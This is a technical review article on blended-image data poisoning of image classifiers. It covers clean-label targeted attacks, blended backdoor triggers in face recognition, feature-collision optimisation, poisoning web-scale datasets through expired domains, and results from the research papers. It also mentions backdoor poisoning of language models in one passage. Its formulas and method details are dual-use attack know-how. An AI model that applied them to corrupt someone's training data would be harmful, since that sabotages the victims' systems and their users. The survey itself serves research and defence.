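# Blended-image data poisoning of multi-class image classifiers

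## Poisoned training images: the background

Blended-image data poisoning is an attack on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. The attacker wants the classifier to put one particular photograph, the target image, in the wrong category. The attacker blends a faint copy of the target image into ordinary pictures from another category, leaves their labels unchanged, and slips them into the data that someone else will use to train a classifier. When the attack works, the trained classifier mislabels the unaltered target image but still classifies almost all other pictures normally. Most of the key experiments date from 2017 to 2021.

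### Training an image classifier

Training needs a neural network and a training set, which is a large collection of images, each with a label such as "frog" or "airplane". An image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The network runs these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The results become the input of the next layer.

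Just before producing its output, the network reduces the image x to a list of numbers called features, written f(x). InceptionV3, which several poisoning experiments use, computes 2,048 features for each image. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in the feature space, which is the set of all possible points. Images that look nothing alike can be close together in this space, while images that look the same to a person can be far apart, and much of what follows depends on this mismatch.

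The final layer turns features into a decision. For each of the C classes it holds one weight per feature, the list w_c, and one extra number b_c, and it computes a score:

s_c(x) = w_c · f(x) + b_c

The classifier labels each picture with the class that has the highest score. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option, so it assigns every picture to one of the C classes, however badly the picture fits.

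At the start of training, the scores are useless. The training program takes a batch of images and computes a loss, usually −log(e^{s_y} / Σ_c e^{s_c}), where s_c is the score for class c and y is the image's label. The loss is small when the labelled class has by far the highest score. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set, often for dozens or hundreds of passes (epochs). It doesn't check whether the labels are sensible. Large networks can also fit nearly all of their training images, including the strange ones. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the central early paper on this attack, used a small network that classified 100% of its training images correctly but only 74.5% of new ones.

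### What a poisoner may want

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the finished model behaves. The US standards institute NIST sorts these attacks by their aim in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), and three of its categories are relevant here.

In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model perform badly on all inputs. Early attacks targeted spam filters. Attackers sent spam containing many words from legitimate mail, and the filters began to block legitimate mail. Anyone who monitors the model's accuracy will notice this kind of attack.

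A backdoor attack is harder to notice. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner, to some training images, and the network learns to associate the trigger with one label. The model then works normally until it receives an image containing the trigger. The attacker or an accomplice therefore has to supply such an image when the model is in use.

In targeted poisoning, in the narrow sense used here, the attacker picks a single image in advance and tries to make the classifier mislabel it, without adding a trigger to the image or changing it in any other way. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, call such attacks "triggerless". They also note that these attacks usually affect only the chosen image, whereas a backdoor usually affects any image that carries the trigger. They regard this difference as a convention of the field,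 since an attacker could design a triggerless attack against a whole collection of images.

Blended-image poisoning is a targeted attack of this kind, and routine accuracy tests are very unlikely to detect it. In one set of experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, a classifier that told dogs from fish was 99.5% accurate on ordinary test images before poisoning. Poisoning lowered its accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 in the worst case. An owner who compared the clean and poisoned versions would probably attribute so small a difference to chance.

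### Why the labels matter

An attacker who can set labels as well as supply images can easily poison a classifier. The attacker takes the target image, such as a photograph of a bird, labels it "dog", and adds it to the training set. Training fits the network to this example along with all the others, so the network answers "dog" when it sees the same photograph later. Shafahi and colleagues describe this as a straightforward one-shot attack. NIST likewise calls label-flipping effective for targeted poisoning, though it describes using several mislabelled samples rather than one. It says this is why researchers mostly study the harder case, where the attacker can't set the labels.

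The harder case is the clean-label attack, in which a human labeller would give every poison image the label it carries. Submitting an unaltered copy of the bird photograph fails here, because the labeller would write "bird" and the attacker would have added a correct training example of the image they want misclassified. The attacker needs a picture that a person will call a dog but that still contains enough of the bird to affect training. Blending is the crudest way to make one. The attacker takes a base image (an ordinary picture of a dog) and replaces a share γ of each pixel's value with the bird's, keeping γ low enough that the dog dominates. The altered picture is the poison image, and "dog" is the base class, the wrong label that the attacker wants for the bird.

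Calling an attack "clean-label" is thus a claim about how people see its images, and it can be false. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined images from several attacks described as clean-label and found obvious distortions in some of them, including a cat that was no longer recognisable.

### The attacker's powers

In this kind of attack, the attacker can add some images to the training set or alter some that are about to enter it, but cannot set labels or change the target image when the classifier is in use. The second restriction separates poisoning from the better-known adversarial examples, in which an attacker makes small changes to the image being classified. Shafahi and colleagues give two situations where an attacker cannot make such changes. A guard beside a face-recognition gate keeps people from wearing odd glasses, and a company that wants a competitor's emails marked as spam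 cannot edit those emails.

The attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the target the base-class label. If the attacker wanted a bird to be classified as a dog and the classifier labels it a truck, the attack has failed.

Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the victim's network, and in the terms they use to describe that knowledge. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, calls an attacker white-box if they have both the training algorithm with its parameters and the labelled data, grey-box if they have one of the two, and black-box if they have neither. By that standard, the attacker in *Poison Frogs!* is grey-box, because they know the network and its weights but nothing about the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues list the same attack as white-box because they classify attacks by whether the attacker prepares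 the poison on the network that the victim will use. Their usage is more practical for reading the experiments. It is plausible for an attacker to know the weights, since many developers build on the same few published networks. A plain blend does not require this knowledge, because it is only a weighted average of two pictures, but the knowledge becomes important once the attacker adds optimised changes to the blend.

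### Getting altered images into a training set

Shafahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who leaves images on the web and waits for a scraper to collect them. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that many practitioners build datasets from uploads and other user contributions without any safeguard against malicious ones. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) argue that the root problem is scale, because models need so much data that organisations automate or outsource its collection and lose trustworthy human supervision.

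Waiting for a scraper is unreliable because the attacker cannot know which images it will take. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that avoids the wait. Many large image datasets are published only as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and every user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. Some of the domain names lapse in the meantime, and an attacker who buys one can choose which pictures later users download from it.

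At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 images. Older lists had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a face dataset from 2010, compared with 0.71% for LAION-400M. To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset, served only error pages from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

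They also tested whether the poisoning would work. Someone who buys a domain controls its pictures but not their captions, so they looked for captions on purchasable domains that already contained a chosen word, such as "apple". For each of ten such words, they took 1,000 entries, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and replaced all the pictures with one unrelated image in a private copy. In a single training run, a model that matches pictures to text assigned six of the ten unrelated images to the chosen class.

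That test used an unaltered image and was another mislabelled-copy attack. The attacker could not write labels but could choose which existing labels to place the image under. Blending is unnecessary when nobody compares images with captions after the download. It is useful when a person or filter does check them, as in smaller curated datasets or when images are labelled after the attacker has supplied them.

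Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the domain attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks. The missing check is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from each file that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets have since added hashes, but checking them also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, mostly because websites re-encode and resize pictures for innocent reasons.

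Some image datasets are still published as lists of addresses. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding one such dataset, Incidents1M, from a published file of addresses, many of which no longer work. The downloader checks that each file arrives complete, which catches truncated images and error pages but would not catch an intact image that a new domain owner had substituted for the original.

Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence of real attacks by searching two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content. They found one suspicious case, which belonged to a domain squatter showing advertisements. For LAION-400M they had to rely on a similarity score, which a carefully chosen replacement might pass, so the search does not settle whether attacks have occurred. NIST lists three documented poisoning incidents, none of which involved an image classifier. They involved a Microsoft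 chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service.

Papers usually express the number of poisoned images an attacker needs as a percentage of the training set, which can mislead. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, success rates changed with no consistent pattern. For text, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean data. That experiment cannot show whether a fixed number is also enough for blended images.

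### Three ways of training

The victim's training method decides which weights can respond to the poison.

- In transfer learning, the victim takes a network that someone has already trained on other data, freezes it, and trains only a new final layer. The features f(x) of every image stay exactly as they were, and the poison can affect only the weights w_c and b_c.
- In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim also starts from a pretrained network but lets all layers change. The poison arrives late, and the features can shift in response to it.
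- In training from scratch, all weights start at random values and the poison images are there from the first epoch.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the first two, transfer learning and fine-tuning. For transfer learning, they kept InceptionV3 frozen and trained a final layer on 900 dog images and 900 fish images. For fine-tuning, they continued training all layers of their small pretrained network for ten epochs with the poison included. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that this network had already been trained on the same images before the poison was added, so the experiment models an attacker who can tamper with the data only for the last few epochs. Their own benchmark uses different data for pretraining and for training the final layer. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) retested several attacks on that benchmark, both with networks trained from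 scratch and with a frozen network.

### The datasets

Papers on these attacks often use three labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, including airplanes, birds, dogs and frogs, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class, each 32×32 pixels. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, at 64×64 pixels. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs, with roughly 730 to 1,300 per class.

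All the poison images in an attack carry the label of one class, the base class, so they make up a larger share of that class than of the whole training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow 500 poison images when a network trains from scratch on CIFAR-10, which is 1% of the training set and 10% of the base class.

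## The blending formula and the two attacks that use it

To blend two pictures, the attacker scales them to the same size and takes a weighted average of every pair of matching pixels:

poison = γ × target + (1 − γ) × base

The opacity γ is the target image's share of the blend. The attacker uses the same γ for every pixel's red, green and blue values. If the red value at some position is 200 in the base image and 40 in the target image, and γ is 0.3, the blended value is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 200 = 12 + 140 = 152.

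A weighted average always lies between its two inputs, so a blend never leaves the range from 0 to 255. Blending changes each base value by γ × (target − base), which is −48 in this example. That is much larger in size than the bound of 2 that Shafahi and colleagues set in one experiment without blending. The change is largest where one image is bright and the other dark, and it is zero where they match, such as a strip of identical pale sky along the top of both photographs.

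Two attacks use this formula. In one, the overlay is a trigger that the attacker must add again when the classifier is in use. In the other, the overlay is the photograph that the attacker wants misclassified.

### A blended trigger

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses blending to plant a backdoor in face-recognition networks. The attacker wants the system to mistake him for someone else, such as an employee allowed into a locked building. He doesn't know the network or the training data, but he can slip in a few images with labels he chooses, perhaps because he is an insider.

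Chen and colleagues used the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, which consists of video frames labelled with the name of the person shown. After dropping people with fewer than 100 images, they had 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They set some aside for making poison images and ten per person for testing. They trained one network, the nine-layer DeepID, from scratch for 450 epochs, and it classified 97.83% of the test faces correctly when trained without poison. They used transfer learning for a second network, the 38-layer VGG-Face.

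To make the poison images, they took faces of randomly chosen people, blended a pattern into each, and labelled them all with the name of one other randomly chosen person. The pattern was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a square of random coloured noise. After training, they blended the same pattern into ordinary faces and counted how many the network recognised as the chosen person with a probability above 0.85. They could use a low opacity in training, where someone might inspect the images, and a higher one afterwards. These are some of their success rates on DeepID:

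| Pattern | Opacity in training | Poison images | Success at opacity 0.1 in use | Success at 0.2 | Success at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | not reported |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | not reported |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2% | 75.4% | not reported |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 577 | 83.7% | 99.6% | not reported |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
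| Noise | 0.1 | 577 | 28.0% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

At an opacity of 0.02, the cartoon changes no pixel value by more than about 5, but 115 such images were enough for an 83% success rate when the attacker later showed the cartoon at 0.2. Using more poison images or a stronger pattern during the attack raised the success rate, while a stronger pattern in training sometimes lowered it. Networks trained on the noise at 0.2 reacted less to faint noise than networks trained on it at 0.1, perhaps because training had tuned them to a particular strength.

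Accuracy on unaltered faces stayed above 97% with up to 577 poison images, and a wrong pattern never produced the attacker's label. A set of 115 poison images was about 0.02% of the training data. Since the average person had about 470 images, those 115 would make up roughly a fifth of the images under the name the attacker chose.

On VGG-Face, the result depended heavily on the pattern. The cartoon, blended at 0.05 in training and 0.2 in use, needed 1,154 poison images to reach a 92.7% success rate, whereas the attack on DeepID had reached 95.7% with 230. The noise, blended at 0.2 and 0.5, reached 99.86% with only 11 images. Pretrained layers therefore made the attack harder with the cartoon and easier with the noise.

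A cartoon blended across the whole picture is hard to use in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also restricted the blend to the outline of a pair of glasses, at 0.2 opacity in training and full opacity in use. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poison images gave a success rate above 90%. With large black-framed reading glasses, the same number gave 7.25%, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the thin frames alter too little of the face. They also photographed five friends in real glasses. For two of them, 20 camera photographs of the other friends and 20 digitally edited faces were enough for the attack to work with the sunglasses from every angle tested. For the other three, some angles still failed after 200 poison images.

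*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula that also covers the glasses. It adds a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that determines which pixels the overlay can change. An opacity of 1 inside a small region produces a pasted patch. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) still uses this version of the attack, creating its poison images with an equivalent formula and giving them the attacker's label.

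Chen and colleagues judged by eye, without testing other people, that the cartoon was plainly visible at an opacity of 0.2 while the noise was still hard to see. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) tested whether people notice blended triggers, as a comparison with their own method of hiding a trigger. They took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made a blended-trigger copy of each, and asked 40 people which of the 50 pictures were genuine. The viewers mistook 1.4% of the blended pictures for genuine ones and rejected 10.1% of the genuine ones. The viewers had learned beforehand how the attack worked and what to look for, which an ordinary labeller would not know.

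*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) includes a method for choosing which images to poison. The method favours images with busy backgrounds, where the Hello Kitty overlay is much harder to see than on a plain white area.

### A blended target

Shafahi and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with the overlay, but object that an attacker often cannot add anything to an image when the classifier is in use. They therefore made the target image itself the overlay. Blended-image poisoning, in the exact sense, has four steps:

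1. The attacker chooses a target image t and a base class that t does not belong to.
2. The attacker takes several base images b₁, b₂, … that really do belong to the base class and computes pᵢ = γt + (1 − γ)bᵢ for each, always with the same t.
3. A labeller who sees only the poison images gives each of them the base-class label, and they enter the training set with it.
4. The victim trains the classifier and later shows it t, with every pixel unchanged. The attack succeeds if the classifier answers with the base class.

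Shafahi and colleagues also add small optimised changes to each blend, but the definition holds with or without them.

Chen and colleagues ran a test that comes close to this attack. They gave their poisoned networks the cartoon pattern alone, with no face underneath, which corresponds to γ = 1 in the formula. The networks always returned the attacker's label, even though the pattern had appeared in training only as a faint overlay.

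There are two reasons not to expect similar success rates from a blended target. First, the cartoon belonged to none of the 1,283 people, so no correctly labelled images of it worked against the attack. A bird from CIFAR-10 belongs to a class in which nearly all the other training images train the network to classify similar pictures as birds. Second, the faces in Chen and colleagues' poison images were labelled as the wrong people, so the pattern was the only reliable clue to the label. A dog with a faint bird blended over it is still correctly labelled "dog", so a network can learn the label from the dog and ignore the bird.

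A backdoor attack can leave the labels correct and still differ from this second attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, divides backdoor attacks into clean-label ones and dirty-label ones, where the attacker changes the label. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), Barni, Kallas and Tondi demonstrated a clean-label attack by laying faint wavy stripes over training images, including traffic signs, and leaving the labels correct. Their attacker still has to put the stripes on an image at the time of use, and can make them stronger then.

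Broader classifications can hide this difference. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, sorts poisoning attacks by whether they target specific images and whether they change labels. A clean-label backdoor aimed at chosen images and an attack with a blended target could fall into the same category. The same poison images could even serve both purposes. An attacker who has blended one bird into many dogs might later submit the bird itself, which is an attack with a blended target, or might blend the bird into a photograph of a truck and submit that, which is a backdoor attack.

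Chen and colleagues also tested a noisy version of the mislabelled-copy attack, which uses neither a trigger nor blending. They made five copies of one person's photograph, added slight random noise to each, and labelled them with somebody else's name. In all ten repetitions, the network gave the wrong name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

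Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker who wants a classifier to mistake Bob for Alice could add Bob to group photographs that include Alice. If Bob really stood in the group, the photograph shows the same person as the target photograph but contains no part of it, so nothing has been blended. If the attacker cut Bob out of the target photograph and pasted him in at full opacity, the two pictures still aren't blended, because each pixel comes from only one of them.

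Whether the group photograph is clean-label depends on what the labeller has to decide. "Alice" is a correct answer for someone checking whether Alice is in the picture, but someone who must name the person shown could just as well write "Bob". The trick may also fail because face-recognition systems often crop each face before training, and a crop of Bob under Alice's name is a mislabelled image.

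They also suggest putting an airplane, the target, in the background of a frog picture. They note that many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label, so a small airplane in the sky need not look suspicious. The image is clean-label as long as the labeller regards the frog as its subject. The method counts as blending only if the airplane is partly transparent, and then only within the airplane's outline. An opaque airplane that covers a tenth of the picture makes up the same share of it as a full-size overlay at γ = 0.1, but a viewer sees a complete object rather than a faint haze over everything. The pasted airplane is also smaller than the original and in a different place, so its pixels don't line up with those of the image that the classifier will receive, and results for full-size blends may not apply to it.

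In the last case, the blend is so strong that the label becomes wrong. This is still blending, because the formula works for any γ, but it is no longer clean-label. No fixed γ marks this change. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) studied how people see blended images because a training technique called mixup uses them. They blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images in steps of 0.1 and asked 70 people to pick the step that others would see as an even mixture. The average choice was close to 0.5, but for 101 of the 249 pairs, at least one version of the test put the midpoint 0.15 or more away from 0.5.

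They then showed blends to another 81 people, told them which two categories each contained, and asked them to estimate the shares. On average, people judged one 50/50 blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. That blend would pass as clean-label if the bird were the base image, which determines the label, but not if the bird were the target and the cat the base. In a blend of 25% dog and 75% airplane, viewers put the dog's share at 42%. These people were looking for both objects, so the figures don't show how often an unsuspecting labeller would choose the wrong one.

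Setting γ too high may expose the attack and may also weaken it. If the labeller labels a dog blended with a bird as "bird", the image works against the attack, just as an unaltered copy of the bird would.

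## Why a blended image can change the label of the target

The target, a bird photograph, is not in the training set, so the network never trains on it with the wrong label. It trains on photographs of dogs labelled "dog", a few of which have a faint bird blended in. If the network then classifies the bird photograph as "dog", it must have learned to do so from the blends. This can happen because the final layer computes scores from features alone, so two images with almost the same features get almost the same scores.

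Shafahi and colleagues first used this fact to build an attack without blending. It worked when the network's features were frozen but failed when all layers could change. They added blending to make the attack work in the second case.

### Feature collision

The attacker looks for an image x that has the features of the target t but the appearance of the base image b. The poison image p is the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

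‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. The first term is the distance between x and the target in feature space, and the second is the distance between x and the base image in pixels. The number β sets the weight of the second term. A larger β keeps the poison image looking more like the base, but makes its features match the target's less closely. A feature collision occurs when the two sets of features nearly coincide.

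Shafahi and colleagues attribute the existence of such images to the complexity and non-linearity of f. The attacker also has far more numbers to adjust than to match, because InceptionV3 takes in 299×299 pixels with three values each, or 268,203 numbers, and reduces them to 2,048 features. The attacker can therefore spread the adjustment so thinly across the image that nobody sees it.

To find the image, the attacker starts from the base image and alternates two steps:

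1. Work out how each pixel value affects the feature distance to the target, and shift all of them slightly in the direction that shortens it.
2. Pull the result back towards the base image by computing (x + λβb) / (1 + λβ), where λ is the size of the shift in the first step.

The second step is a weighted average. If λβ is 0.25, the new image is 80% the current one and 20% the base. In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues repeated the two steps up to 1,000 times, stopping earlier if the new image's features came within 3 units of the target's, the smallest distance between any two of their training images.

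StingRay, a slightly older attack described in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), applies a similar idea to many kinds of data. It picks correctly labelled examples that are already near the target and copies some of the target's characteristics into them. For example, to get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, the attacker gives harmless apps some of the permissions that the malicious app requests. If the poisoned examples are closer to the target, the attacker needs fewer of them, but a labeller is more likely to give them a different label. Shafahi and colleagues object that the attack requires at least 12.5% of every training batch to be poisoned, which they consider unrealistic.

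### One poison image against a frozen network

The first experiment was the dog-and-fish test on the frozen InceptionV3. Shafahi and colleagues used each of 1,099 test images (698 dogs and 401 fish) in turn as the target. For each target, they made one poison image from a picture of the other class, added it to the 1,800 training images, and trained a new final layer from random starting values for 100 epochs.

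All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, and accuracy on other images barely fell. An earlier method by Koh and Liang, which used estimates of how much each training image influences a prediction, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The success rate stayed at 100% when Shafahi and colleagues replaced the β term with a pixel bound of 2.

The reason lies in the final layer. Take a fish as the target and a dog as the base. The poison image looks like a dog and carries the label "dog", but its features are those of the fish, so a final layer trained on clean data would answer "fish". Training has to correct this error, and the only weights it can change are those of the final layer. Let m(x) be the dog score minus the fish score for an image x. Then

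m(t) − m(p) = (w_dog − w_fish) · (f(t) − f(p))

If the target and the poison image have identical features, the right-hand side is zero, and any final layer that classifies one as "dog" must classify the other as "dog" too. If their features differ slightly, the two values of m can differ by at most the length of w_dog − w_fish times the length of the feature difference. The target then gets the same label as the poison image, as long as training puts the poison image far enough on the dog side of the decision boundary.

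The boundary between the two territories is the set of points where m is zero. It is flat, and w_dog − w_fish sets its direction. Shafahi and colleagues compared the boundaries of the clean and poisoned networks and found that one added image rotated the boundary by an average of 23 degrees, mostly in the first epoch.

Nobody should expect a 100% success rate in general, because the final layer here had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images to fit. With more weights than images, and no duplicate images, the layer can always fit every image, including the poison. With a much larger training set, the final layer might misclassify the poison image, and the target would then keep its correct label too. Adding a third class did not break the attack, but the layer still had more weights than training images in that test.

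### Why one poison image fails when all layers train

The argument above holds only if f stays fixed. End-to-end fine-tuning changes f, so two images that start with the same features can end with different ones.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their CIFAR-10 network, a scaled-down version of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. The target was an airplane and the base was a frog. They ran 12,000 rounds of the two-step procedure to make one poison image.

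In a two-dimensional projection of the network's 193 features, one axis ran from the average airplane to the average frog, and the other helped show the position of the boundary between the two classes. Before retraining, the poison frog lay on top of the target, among the airplanes. After retraining, the boundary had hardly moved, but the poison frog was back among the frogs, and the target was still among the airplanes.

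Their explanation is that the poison image exploits flaws in the filters of the early layers, which respond to small pixel changes that have nothing to do with frogs or airplanes. Training on the poison frog with the label "frog" pushes the network to correct those flaws. The victim's training therefore works against the attacker's optimisation, and it comes last. The plots support part of this explanation. They show that the features move while the final layer does not, so the correction must happen before the final layer, but they do not show which of the earlier layers made it.

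### What the blend and the varied bases add

Shafahi and colleagues then put a faint copy of the target into the poison image before optimising it. In the formula, the blend γt + (1 − γ)b replaces b. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), which repeats their set-up to test a defence, also describes the blend as the starting point of the optimisation, with β set to 0.1.

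They offer an intuition for why this helps: the blend creates an overlap in features that the network cannot easily separate. The arithmetic of the first layer supports them. Before the non-linear function, each output of that layer is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. Write W for the weights and c for the constants. Then for any W and c,

W(γt + (1 − γ)b) + c = γ(Wt + c) + (1 − γ)(Wb + c)

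At 30% opacity, the blend's sums are always 30% the target's and 70% the base's, however training changes the filters. An optimised change δ adds Wδ to the sums, but training can shrink Wδ by altering W, often with little effect on other images. If training made the filters stop responding to the faint bird in the blend, they would also stop responding to the bird in the target photograph.

The exact relation no longer holds after the non-linear function that follows. Later layers can still learn to treat a faint bird differently from a solid one, so the blend makes separation harder but still possible.

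The network can learn whatever is peculiar to a single blended image. The same is true of fifty poison images made from a single frog, since they all show that frog. Shafahi and colleagues compare this case to adversarial training, a defence in which the owner trains a network on manipulated images to make it robust to them.

The network can't use that shortcut when the bases are fifty different frogs. To keep classifying the target as an airplane, it has to find features that separate the target from all fifty poison images. The average of the fifty blends is γt + (1 − γ) times the average of the fifty base images. Frogs in different poses average out to a blur, but the airplane is in the same place in every image and keeps its full 30% weight. Besides the fact that they all show frogs, the main thing these images have in common is the faint airplane. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that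 a varied set of bases keeps a "moderately-sized network" from learning features of the target that the poison images lack. A larger network might be able to learn them.

Optimising the blend probably discourages the network from predicting the label from the frog alone and ignoring the overlay. With the usual loss, the gradient from an image on the score of its own label is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability that the network already assigns to that label. A plain blend that the network already classifies as a frog with 99% probability therefore has almost no effect on training. The network initially classifies an optimised blend as an airplane, so training has to correct the error.

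In the plots of the fully trainable network, all fifty poison images moved from the airplanes to the frogs during retraining, and the target moved with them. The boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree as the target's features crossed it. In the frozen network, the features had stayed fixed and the boundary had rotated by 23 degrees.

Training can move the target's features in this way without a collision. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) optimised their poison images for their effect on the next few training steps and ignored feature distance. In one successful attack with five poison images, a similar plot showed that none of them overlapped the target or lay among images of its class, yet the target still crossed the boundary.

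### The CIFAR-10 results

Shafahi and colleagues tested the full method with 1 to 70 poison images, running 30 trials for each number with a random target and random base images from the test set. With 50 poison dogs at 30% opacity, the classifier labeled about 60% of the target birds as dogs. Fifty images are 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 1% of its dogs. The success rate rose with the number of poison images and was lower at 20% opacity. In a second experiment, with airplanes as targets and frogs as bases, 53% of random targets changed label.

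Thirty trials give only a rough estimate, since 18 successes in 30 is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 75%. Small differences between neighbouring points on these curves therefore mean little. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that all the trials used the same pretrained network and a few fixed pairs of classes, although success varies a great deal from pair to pair. Their version of the fine-tuning experiment had a 92% success rate over 100 trials spread across ten networks.

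The attack is closely tied to one picture. Mirroring the target image left to right before showing it to the poisoned network reduced the success rate to 7%. A person sees the same bird in the mirrored image, but its pixels no longer line up with those that the attacker used.

### Whether blending alone is enough

The full method combines blending, varied base images and optimisation. Shafahi and colleagues removed one component at a time, a test called an ablation, and concluded that the attack needs all three. With 50 poison frog images, the complete attack succeeded. It failed when they made all the poison images from one base image, left out the optimisation, or left out the blending.

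The ablation is weak evidence because it includes no success rates and shows feature plots for only one target, an airplane to which the clean network gave a probability of roughly 70%. Even the complete attack fails on 47% of random airplanes, so a reduced version that worked half the time, or a third of the time, could easily fail on this one.

A comparison by Huang and colleagues gives some further support for the blend. They tested their method and the older one by Shafahi and colleagues under the same fine-tuning conditions, at overlay opacities of 30% and zero, and report that the older method fails without the overlay. This result agrees with the argument about the early layers, though it is not a fully independent check because the two papers share authors.

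The need for optimisation is much less certain. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, appear to have tested plain blending. They were studying a way to hide the overlay, in which the attacker prepares a large picture that looks like an ordinary cat and turns into a blend of cat and dog only when the training software shrinks it to the network's input size. For comparison, they also ran the attack with ordinary visible blends.

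The researchers used CIFAR-10 and a different small network, picked 50 random pairs of classes with one random target each, and set the opacity to 0.3. They describe the poison images only by the blending formula and mention no optimisation. They report that the success rate rose with the number of poison images and matched the results of Shafahi and colleagues. Hiding the blends reduced the success rate only slightly. A variant that adjusts the colours to evade detection also reduced it slightly. They attributed this to a weaker overlay in parts of the image, which is consistent with the overlay causing the label to change.

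This appears to contradict the ablation, and 50 pairs of classes are better evidence than one airplane. But Quiring and Rieck write that they follow the experimental set-up of Shafahi and colleagues, which includes the optimisation, and they give the success rates only as curves. If they added the optimised changes without describing them, the two results agree. Otherwise, plain blends work about as well as optimised ones, at least on small networks. Testing the same targets and base images with and without the optimisation would show whether this is true.

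Plain blends are useful for attacking semi-supervised learning, where the victim trains on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who adds the target image to the unlabelled set, along with a series of blends between a labelled picture of the chosen class and the target. In its simplest form, the attack blends the two images pixel by pixel, with the target's share rising from 0 to 1 across the series. The network first learns the labelled picture. Semi-supervised training then encourages it to give similar images the same label, so the label spreads from each blend to the next until it reaches the target.

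That attack needs no optimisation, but it works for a different reason. The target is in the training data, the blends have no human-assigned labels, and the training method spreads labels between neighbouring images by design. The attack's success is therefore not evidence that correctly labelled blends would be enough in ordinary supervised training.

### Which targets change label most easily

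Some photographs are much easier targets than others. Shafahi and colleagues expected the attack to work best on outliers, images that lie far from the rest of their class, because a network can label an outlier differently without misclassifying many other images. An image close to the boundary between classes should also be easy, since its features are already close to those of the other class.

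"Poison Frogs!" tested the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the lowest confidence, attacking each with 50 poison frogs at 30% opacity. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of random airplanes. If the second figure comes from 30 trials, like the rest of that curve, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in seven. Low confidence is also a better measure of closeness to the boundary than of distance from other airplanes, so the test does not show which of the two would explain a higher success rate.

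*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports much larger numbers, but for attacks without blending. It scores each target by how consistently 100 clean networks classify it correctly throughout 40 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. For networks trained from scratch, the study used gradient matching, which makes small optimised changes to the base images. The attack succeeded in 93.83% of attempts against the least consistently classified airplanes and 47.28% against the most consistently classified.

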